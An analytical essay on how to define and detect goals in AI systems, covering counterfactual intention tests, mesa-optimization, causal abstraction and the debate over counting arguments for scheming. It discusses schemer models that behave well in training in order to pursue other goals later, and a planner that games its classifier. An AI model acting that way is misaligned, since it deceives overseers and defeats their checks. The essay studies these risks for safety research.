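Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right on slippery ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

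0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. If both changes happen together, right is again the better choice. A mouse that simply likes going right would do so in all four cases.

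The mouse must be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine it playing many rounds, so that it can learn from earlier ones and adapt to a change that lasts through all of them. If they changed a single round without warning, the mouse would have no chance to adapt, and its failure to respond would show nothing about its goal.

Experiments of this kind can also separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to how slippery the ice is, which affects where it ends up, but that doesn't show that it cares about its position for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice no longer affects anything, which rules out changes in behavior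 that have nothing to do with the consequences.

Counterfactual definitions can distinguish a final goal from a necessary step toward it, which maximum entropy goal-directedness cannot do. Suppose an AI system seems to earn money only to fund a laboratory. An experimenter could guarantee the laboratory's funding regardless of what the system earned, and see whether it still adapted to new ways of making money. If it did, it would value money for some other reason.

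Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. The proof assumes that the system chooses the best available policy after every change, that it doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason, and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. These assumptions are demanding, and without them the procedure can find decisions where there are none.

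### Whose goal is it?

Under this definition, a system may count as an agent only when considered together with the process that created it, which matters for trained networks. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

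Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would adapt if actions had different consequences, but a policy with fixed weights generally wouldn't, so they count the training process as the agent. They consider this insight important because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Including the training process, however, can give the wrong operative goal. In CoinRun, training adapts to where the coin is, which suggests the goal "get the coin". But the agent already trained on the original levels did not adapt when the coin was moved, and developers need to know what the network they deploy will do.

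The choice of boundary matters within a network too. Kenton and colleagues treat an actor and the critic whose advice it follows as two agents. The critic tries to match its estimates to the actual reward, and the actor tries to choose whatever the critic rates highest. If the world changes but the critic's estimates stay the same, the actor has no reason to adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept that a coarser description with a single agent is also accurate, so the experiments don't establish a single correct way to divide up the system.

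### Defining intention

Ward and colleagues use similar counterfactuals to define the intention with which an agent acts. They build the definition in three steps, each fixing a problem with the previous one.

In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

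In this sense, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to obtain the beans and to resist being switched off, because it could skip either step if its result were guaranteed. An intention may be only a step toward the goal, and telling them apart requires breaking the link between them, as in the mouse experiment.

The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She also starts getting the charity's newsletter as a side effect. Suppose the donation costs 3, each benefit is worth 2 to her and the newsletter is worth nothing. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate, but all three together make donating worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, not donating would be worth only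 2, so she would still donate. The simple version therefore implies, absurdly, that she didn't intend any of the three benefits.

So Ward and colleagues define intention using sets of outcomes. An outcome is intended if it belongs to a set that would make the alternative just as good if the whole set were guaranteed, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. With these numbers, any two of the three benefits form such a set, because keeping the money and getting both benefits is worth 4. Alice therefore intends all three. The newsletter isn't in any such set, because removing it from a set makes no difference. If helping people were worth 4 to her and the other benefits 1 each, the definition would correctly count helping people as her only intention, since she would donate for that reason alone.

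The last step excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. But if a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, since it would have happened whatever the spy did. The definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular settings, or ways that chance events can turn out, and it requires the set of settings to be as small as possible too.

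In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative it could have followed and U its utility. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the settings W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y in W fixed as π would have made it],

where E stands for the expected value, and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The right-hand side gives the alternative policy the benefit of those outcomes for free. If that is enough to make it as good as π, then those outcomes are why the agent prefers π.

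### From beliefs to behavior

The inequality can describe either the world or the agent's beliefs about it, and the two may differ. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

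Their subjective definition therefore uses the agent's own beliefs about causes and effects, and its own utility function. Both are hard to read from a neural network, so they add a behavioral definition based on the observer's understanding of the world, without a utility function. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is guaranteed, again with the smallest possible sets.

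Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention, and it must follow its current policy over the alternative only if that policy is strictly better. Without the second condition, Alice might keep watering her plants even if they were sure to grow and watering them took no effort. Someone watching her would then wrongly conclude that she never cared whether they grew.

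Real systems are never robustly optimal, so researchers have to hope that the definitions roughly agree for systems that adapt well. In support, Ward and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's result that a system that stays close to optimal under interventions must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. A rat acting out of habit, or an agent that hasn't noticed a change, is far from meeting this near-optimality condition.

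### CoinRun and GPT-4

In CoinRun, the closest we can come to guaranteeing that the agent gets the coin is to put the coin right in front of it. The original agent still headed for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end in the same situation, so they conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

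They qualify the first verdict because they did not test every set of outcomes that includes the coin. The experiment shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's route. It could still have been one of several reasons, as the tax deduction was for Alice. This is plausible because the coin did seem to somewhat affect the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

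Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. They argued that the definition approximately fits GPT-4 because the model adapts to what its prompt describes. In one dialogue, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

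In another dialogue, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but carried on when the user mentioned an apple, so it intended "banana" and not "apple". When GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to elicit "monkey" first and then "banana", so the test also identified "monkey" as an intermediate goal.

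These dialogues are demonstrations, not measurements. A model's replies can depend on small details of wording, and Ward and colleagues had to assume that any difference in meaning counted as a change of policy. The banana dialogues also recover only a goal that the experimenters had just given the model. Identifying goals that training produced is harder, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

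### When guaranteeing an outcome changes something else

The test appears to give the wrong verdict on one of their dialogues. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a foreign-language text that explained how to make something dangerous, and it did. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Because GPT-4 refused once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make the dangerous thing.

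Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named it, much as Louis did not recognize his uncle. In that case it never intended to spread the knowledge, and the observers were wrong about its beliefs. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the verdict might be correct.

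We can't tell from the dialogue which of these explanations is right. An experimenter usually has to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed, and the sentence that does this can also reveal the topic, suggest a role or make a rule more salient. The heart-attack dialogue has the same weakness. One precaution is to guarantee the same outcome in several ways and check that the behavior changes each time. Another is to train the belief into the model, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader, so that the prompt contains no conspicuous sentence.

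Testing every set of outcomes is also impractical. Twenty possible outcomes form more than a million sets, even before counting the settings. Researchers have to test the few sets they think are plausible, so they will miss any reason they didn't think of.

The behavioral definition may also apply too widely. Ward and colleagues accept that it may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts under intervention. If another heater keeps a room at 20 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 leaves its own heater off. If this counts as adapting, then under this definition the thermostat intended to warm the room. But it fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it doesn't adapt when someone rewires its heater to cool the room.

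The disagreement is about what counts as a change of policy. The thermostat follows one fixed rule throughout, so a new temperature reading changes its action but, strictly speaking, not its policy. But GPT-4's weights are also fixed during a conversation, and Ward and colleagues still counted a different reply as a different policy. They can answer that a prompt can describe a new situation and lead GPT-4 to a suitable new response, which no thermostat can do. That difference is real but seems to be one of degree, and the definition includes no threshold for how much flexibility is enough.

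Ward and colleagues suggest that ascribing intentions to a system is more appropriate the better it fits the model of a rational agent. The counterfactual test therefore still relies on part of the behavioral criterion, since someone must judge how well the rational-agent model predicts the system before trusting the test. Varied interventions make this judgment easier. A system that adapts when the outcome is guaranteed, when the effects of its actions are reversed and when a new route opens up is much less like a thermostat than one that passes a single test.

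Even then, seeing that a system adapts doesn't show how it does so. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that devaluation tasks are simple, and that a system can solve a simple task in many ways. Two networks could pass the same tests even if one represents the outcome and chooses actions that lead to it, while the other has learned a separate response to each kind of change the experimenters tried.

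## Mechanistic definitions: the goal is an internal variable that steers action

Of those two networks, only the one that represents the outcome has a goal under the mechanistic criterion, however well the other behaves.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't optimizing for that outcome. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible caps for one that worked. Most image classifiers are similar. Training selected them for low error, but they don't search for anything themselves. So whether a system optimizes depends on the algorithm it runs, and can't be determined from its outputs alone.

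The best argument for looking inside a network is that researchers who could read its objective could predict what it would do in untested situations, including ones too dangerous to test. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network that searches for good plans to keep pursuing its own objective when its surroundings change, because it computes its actions from that objective. A commenter on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay that develops this approach, qualifies the argument by noting that if two maze-solvers behaved alike in every possible situation, the difference between their internals would be irrelevant. The difference matters because they may behave alike only in the situations someone has tried.

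### What counts as an internal goal

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces such a network, they call its objective the mesa-objective, which would be the goal that drives its behavior. They distinguish this from the behavioral objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the network's behavior. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective (behaving like a bottle cap), though it has no mesa-objective.

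This definition is demanding, and the researchers who proposed it say they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a somewhat less demanding definition, in which a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to certain favored outcomes.

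The clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the environment, another predicts how actions will change it, and the third predicts the reward in each state. Before acting, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the reward predictor has learned to represent desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. It helps to separate goals from skill because, if the reward predictor is biased, a better model of the environment will make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

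Most networks have no part labeled "reward predictor". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that a single network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, but leaves open how much networks do this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system goal-directed to the extent that we can separate it into a fairly compact goal and a process that optimizes for it. The essay conjectures that systems that reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments will have this structure, but does not settle whether a large enough collection of heuristics could also achieve such goals.

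Xu and Rivera also look at internals, but they call a policy more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from optimizing a sparse reward, which depends on only a few states or events. To approximate this in a language model, they fine-tuned the older model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. One version learned from a single random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and another learned from all the tokens. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their activations, then applied it to models fine-tuned on other math problems. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, then those trained on ten, then those trained on all.

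The activations therefore contain information about how the model was trained. It is much less clear that this information reflects goal-directedness, since learning from one token per text doesn't seem much like pursuing a distant outcome. The classifier also doesn't identify any outcome that the model pursues. Xu and Rivera base their definition on the intentional stance and make no assumptions about internal structure, so they are using an internal measurement to support a behavioral definition.

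### Testing a candidate variable

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Suppose such a network steers a robot, and researchers think they have found activations that store the location of its target. They could test this in several increasingly demanding ways.

The least demanding test is whether a probe can decode the door's location from the activations. A network can pass this test without using the location. For example, the robot may follow the left-hand wall, which led to the door in every training maze. In that case, changing the stored location won't affect its route.

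Suppose changing the stored location does make the robot take a different turn at the next fork. The researchers then erase the location, but the robot still reaches the door, because the network has a second copy of the location or falls back on following the wall. The variable influences the robot, but the robot doesn't need it to reach the door. If there is a second copy, the network may still be pursuing the door, so this result isn't always evidence that the network lacks that goal.

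In another network, erasing the location might make the robot stop moving. Even then, the variable may only trigger a fixed routine, such as turning right at every fork whenever the network detects a door. Erasing the location would stop that routine, but replacing it with another location would leave the route unchanged. Erasing activations may also just damage something the robot needs in order to move.

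A much better test is to write a new location into the internal variable and see whether the robot takes a short route there around the walls. If it only turns toward the location and gets stuck at the first wall, it fails. A network could still pass this test by learning a separate route to every square in its training layouts, but then the robot wouldn't reach a new location in an unfamiliar layout. The most demanding test is therefore whether all of these results hold in new situations.

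A variable that passes all of these tests might still store only the next junction on the way to the door. The robot would then competently go to any junction the researchers wrote into it, and continue to the door. To rule this out, the researchers would need to watch what the robot does after it arrives.

They would also need to know what normally sets the variable. Suppose they put the robot in a maze with blue doors and a red vase, the variable takes on the vase's location, and the robot goes to the vase. The network's goal could be to reach doors, with the vase misclassified as one, or to reach red things, with the vase classified correctly.

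In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt the view that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. But calling a state wrong requires preferring a simple description of the system that fits imperfectly over a more complicated one that fits exactly. Inspecting the robot's network shows that the vase sets the variable, but it doesn't determine which description to prefer.

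### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction generalizes the idea behind writing in a new location. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on networks' internals. The method starts with a simple causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. For the robot, the variables could be its position, the layout, the target and the next move. The rule for the next move would be "take the first step of the shortest route to the target".

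A network implements this model if we can translate the network's states into values of the model's variables in a way that also works for interventions. Let τ translate states and ω translate interventions. Then for every intervention i in the chosen set,

τ(result of running the network with i) = result of running the model with ω(i).

If we change the network, run it and translate the result into the model's terms, we should get the same answer as if we had made the corresponding change in the model and run that instead. The network must therefore match the model's outputs and also respond as the model does when someone changes its target.

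A standard example is the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious causal model checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that does this. For the first pair, with inputs x₁ and x₂, it computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both numbers are 0 if the inputs match, and one is positive if they don't, so together they correspond to the causal model's variable "the first pair matches". If the inputs are all 0 or 1 and the first pair matches, replacing these two numbers with those from a pair that doesn't match should reverse the network's answer. This is because changing the variable from true to false reverses the causal model's answer.

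Trained networks rarely represent each variable of a causal model in a separate group of neurons. Researchers who examined a network trained on this task found no such groups. They found a correspondence only after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable could be a weighted combination of many neurons. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Its usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

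### Can any network implement any model?

If researchers can use any translation they like, causal abstraction becomes trivial. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. The network must also be large enough to accommodate the algorithm.

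The reason is roughly that the activations uniquely identify the input. A complicated enough translation can recover the network's input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variables from that input and label the activations accordingly. After an intervention, it can map to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The translation therefore performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

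This is a serious problem for identifying goals. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, a flexible enough translation could match the agent to either goal there.

Sutter and colleagues also show that the problem arises in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Using a flexible nonlinear translation, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

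One response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In a larger model, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But the match was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear translation may perform part of the task. The restriction can also miss real structure, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly.

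Geiger and colleagues, in contrast, accept that a network implements a model even under a contrived translation, because the translation lets researchers control the network. But they think not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear translation, for example, had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on.

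A translation fitted to known mazes can make a network appear to contain almost any target variable, so success in those mazes is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if researchers fix the translation in advance and it correctly predicts where the robot will go in new mazes.

### When patching creates the effect

Even a simple linear intervention can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, so it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0. The third carries x to the output.

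Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. If we instead patch only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction doesn't normally carry the input through the network, but the patch makes it look as if it does. The disconnected first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transferred it to the dormant second unit.

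Makelov and colleagues found what they consider the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences like those about Juana and Kristi. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names. In one layer, patching a single direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while patching the whole layer strengthened that preference by 8%. When they took out the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the effect of the patch fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main channel between layers had an effect of 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference on average. After the same correction, its effect was still 127.5%.

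Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the suspicious patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so patching one of them matters if it removes half of the model's preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

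Wu and colleagues also argue that the correction rejects genuine directions. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network and calculate that the output after patching falls from 5 to 1.8. But the output falls only because they leave the corrected direction shorter than unit length. If we patch along the full line it defines, as Makelov and colleagues do, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the example doesn't show that the correction fails.

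They have a better point about the copying network. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction between "illusory" and genuine directions is artificial there, because rotating the network's hidden units would swap the two directions' roles, but answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. That makes the distinction more meaningful in real networks, though it still depends on treating those components as the natural parts.

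Searching for a goal by looking for activations that redirect the robot may turn up a way to steer it that the network never uses. One warning sign would be that patching part of a layer redirects the robot but patching the whole layer does not.

### Goals without a single location

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network lacks a variable because no single part contains it. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the most relevant layer, patching any single head never produced the predicted answer. Patching the two most important heads together produced it less than 20% of the time, while patching the combined output of all the layer's heads produced it about 48% of the time. A goal could also be spread across several components, and researchers who tested them one at a time would miss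 it.

Rajcic and Søgaard make the more general objection that different systems can pursue the same goal with very different internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, which is a reason to doubt that a goal detector built for one network will work on another. They did not try intervening on activations, so their result doesn't rule out finding a goal within a single network that way.

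They also argue that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Their example is a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. You couldn't tell from its internals alone that it is after cheese. A defender of the mechanistic criterion can accept this and include whatever normally sets the internal variable in the description of the goal. But if a developer wanted the mouse to find cheese, "something yellow" is a proxy, and it would be a mistake to overlook that because the yellow things around the mouse are usually cheese.

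Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of real mice in which neurons tracked how far a mouse had progressed through a task, and they conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If they are right, such a mouse has no goal under a strict mechanistic criterion, even if it would change its route whenever the reward moved. Defenders of the criterion could count tracking progress toward an outcome as representing it, but they would then have to explain how this differs from a well-organized set of heuristics.

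## The view that networks have no goal apart from their learned behaviors

Goal reductionists think that a network contains only a well-organized set of heuristics. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe a network as a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate. People may say that the network has a goal if this explains its behavior compactly, and a self-aware network might say the same of itself, but in either case the goal is inferred from the behaviors. Goal realists think instead that the network behaves as it does because of its goal.

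### The goal slot and the counting argument

Belrose and Pope attack goal realism as part of a reply to the counting argument for scheming, which they take from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. A scheming model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. According to the counting argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so we should expect a schemer unless something favors the alternatives. People still argue this way, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives a version in which a superintelligent AI could end up with any of a vast range of goals, few of them compatible with human survival.

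Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorize their training examples and fail to generalize. They consider a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions get all the training problems right. Almost all of these functions fail on other problems, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Counting the functions that fit the training data is therefore a poor way to predict which one training will produce.

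A defender of the counting argument could reply that it makes sense to spread probability evenly over possible goals, even though it makes no sense to do so over behaviors. This might make sense under a picture of networks that Carlsmith finds in some discussions of scheming. In this picture, a network has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", and putting a new goal in the slot would redirect all the network's abilities toward it. Belrose and Pope argue against the goal slot to rebut this reply.

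They argue that a slot would be inefficient. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only that goal. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by combining separately trained modules. A commenter replied that whole-system training can still produce modules, as evolution did in living things. How inefficient a slot is also depends on the task. It would be wasted on the CoinRun agent, which only ever did one thing, but a language model has to do something different in every conversation.

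Another argument for this view is that even an explicit internal objective might not be the system's goal. In one thought experiment, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a very large N, the system would find plans that fool the classifier rather than brilliant ways to avoid lawsuits. One such plan would tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

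This is a good warning against trusting the label on an internal variable. But a goal realist can reply that the planner's goal was always a low classifier score, which endless cleaning achieves. A stronger argument for reductionists is that the planner wouldn't pursue a low score by every available means. It would hack the classifier, for example, only if the language model happened to propose this and the classifier happened to score that plan well. An internal objective can select among plans without making the whole system pursue that objective resourcefully.

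They also borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but in a frog's surroundings small black dots are usually flies, so a frog that snaps at dots eats just as well. Natural selection therefore can't favor snapping at flies over snapping at dots, which Fodor took to be a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope conclude that frogs have no inner goal precise enough to distinguish flies from dots. In their view, evolution and training only need to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to encounter.

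This view is reassuring only if developers know what situations the network will face. Whether a frog is after flies or dots may not matter until it meets dots that aren't flies. Similarly, the CoinRun agents behaved properly in every training level, and "get the coin" and "go right" called for different behavior only when someone moved the coin.

In a footnote, they give a more general reason to put behavior first. An agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, and this kind of dependence usually indicates that behavior is the more basic of the two. But the dependence doesn't determine which one explains the other. A lock's combination can't change without changing which numbers open it, yet the setting of the parts inside explains why those numbers work.

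### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith replies that explicitly represented goals clearly help to explain what people do. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and understand that the flight will take them there. He worries that goal reductionism can't capture this, and thinks that a model that reasons about its goals as strategically as people do would have goals in a fairly full sense. He grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thinner sense.

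He also defends a looser version of the counting argument that doesn't depend on a slot. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob once played golf in a city full of movie theaters shouldn't do much to change that. Likewise, the fact that networks don't just memorize is evidence against scheming only if whatever explains it also works against scheming. Belrose and Pope had already rejected the looser version because they think it still assumes that more "ways" to become a schemer make scheming more likely.

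CoinRun gives some support to both sides. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, the failure became much rarer, even though countless strange policies would still have fit the training data. One commenter cited this result as evidence against crude counting arguments. Another replied that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme, and that a capable schemer would perform well on any levels its developers added.

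Another commenter's chess example bears more directly on goal reductionism. In it, nobody has ever seen a certain chess program promote a pawn to a knight, which is rarely the best choice. The program's past behaviors give no reason to expect it to do this. But if we assume it is trying to win, we can predict that it will do so whenever it needs a knight to win.

A reductionist can answer that heuristics also carry over to new positions. A program that has learned to value knight forks might choose the knight without representing victory. So the prediction doesn't establish that the program contains a separate goal, though it does show that describing the program as "trying to win" does more than summarize its past moves. If such predictions keep succeeding in unfamiliar positions, a reductionist has to explain why so many separate heuristics promote the same outcome.

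### Goals made of parts can still be real

Belrose and Pope list Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland among the philosophers who hold some form of goal reductionism, but the two disagree about whether beliefs and similar mental states exist. Churchland denies that they do. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a "mild realism" about them, though he doesn't think each belief is a separate thing in the head. Likewise, claiming that goals consist of simpler things, such as heuristics or weights, is different from claiming that there are no goals.

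By Dennett's test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. He illustrates this with frames of 900 dots, printed as alternating black and white bars with some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, "bars, except for these dots" is much shorter. Even if a random quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs only about 730 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. If half are wrong, no description of this kind is shorter than the list, so the pattern is no longer present.

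His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbors stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off or stay off. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. To predict its next move, they could apply the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or work out White's best move. The second method may occasionally fail, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

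The rule doesn't mention chess or goals, and the grid contains only cells, but by Dennett's test the pattern of trying to win is real. So even if Belrose and Pope are right that goals consist of heuristics, networks could still have goals. Belrose and Pope seem to accept this, since they say that "pursuing a goal" can be a useful description of an AI, and in the discussion of their essay they denied meaning that no AI would fit that description.

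Dennett also argues that such patterns have effects. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. The message people can read on the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's color or lettering does, and an experimenter could confirm this by changing each separately. Dennett considers a pattern that predicts in this way to be a cause.

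Many goal realists still want more than this. Dennett compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which shape birds' wings without being written down anywhere in them. Similarly, a network could have a real goal that no internal variable represents, and so fail the mechanistic criterion.

Dennett also thinks that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret Ella's beliefs and desires, and over the years they predict her behavior about equally well. They sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life, and each treats their own wrong predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real state of mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a similar possibility for AI systems, where several attributions of beliefs and goals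 might predict equally well in the situations that matter. This would be worrying for developers if two interpretations were equally good on average but disagreed about something dangerous.

Philosophers disagree about how much realism Dennett's test supports. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, in which a system fits a pattern well only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This test would help with the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because a translation flexible enough to match almost any network to almost any algorithm would probably need too long a program to pass.

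### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen, not an objective property of the system. They give four main reasons.

One question is how finely to specify a goal, or its granularity. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under two hours. In general, if statements p₁, …, pₙ describe the goal, one can always add another condition, pₙ₊₁, and ask whether it was part of the goal too. One can also replace a condition with a similar one. If a mouse wants to obtain cheese, for example, one can ask whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it.

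An experiment can often answer a particular question of this kind. For example, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to see whether their agent was heading for it. No series of experiments can answer all such questions, and some may have no answer because the system behaves erratically in those cases. But not every answer is a matter of opinion. Whether the agent seeks the coin or the right-hand side is a definite question, and developers can ask it without asking whether the agent would also accept a slightly smaller coin.

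Another reason they give is multiple realizability, meaning that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal mechanisms. Even one network might contain several algorithms for finding cheese. But we may still be able to find out what drives a particular network, just as a repairer can find out whether a particular clock runs on a spring or quartz.

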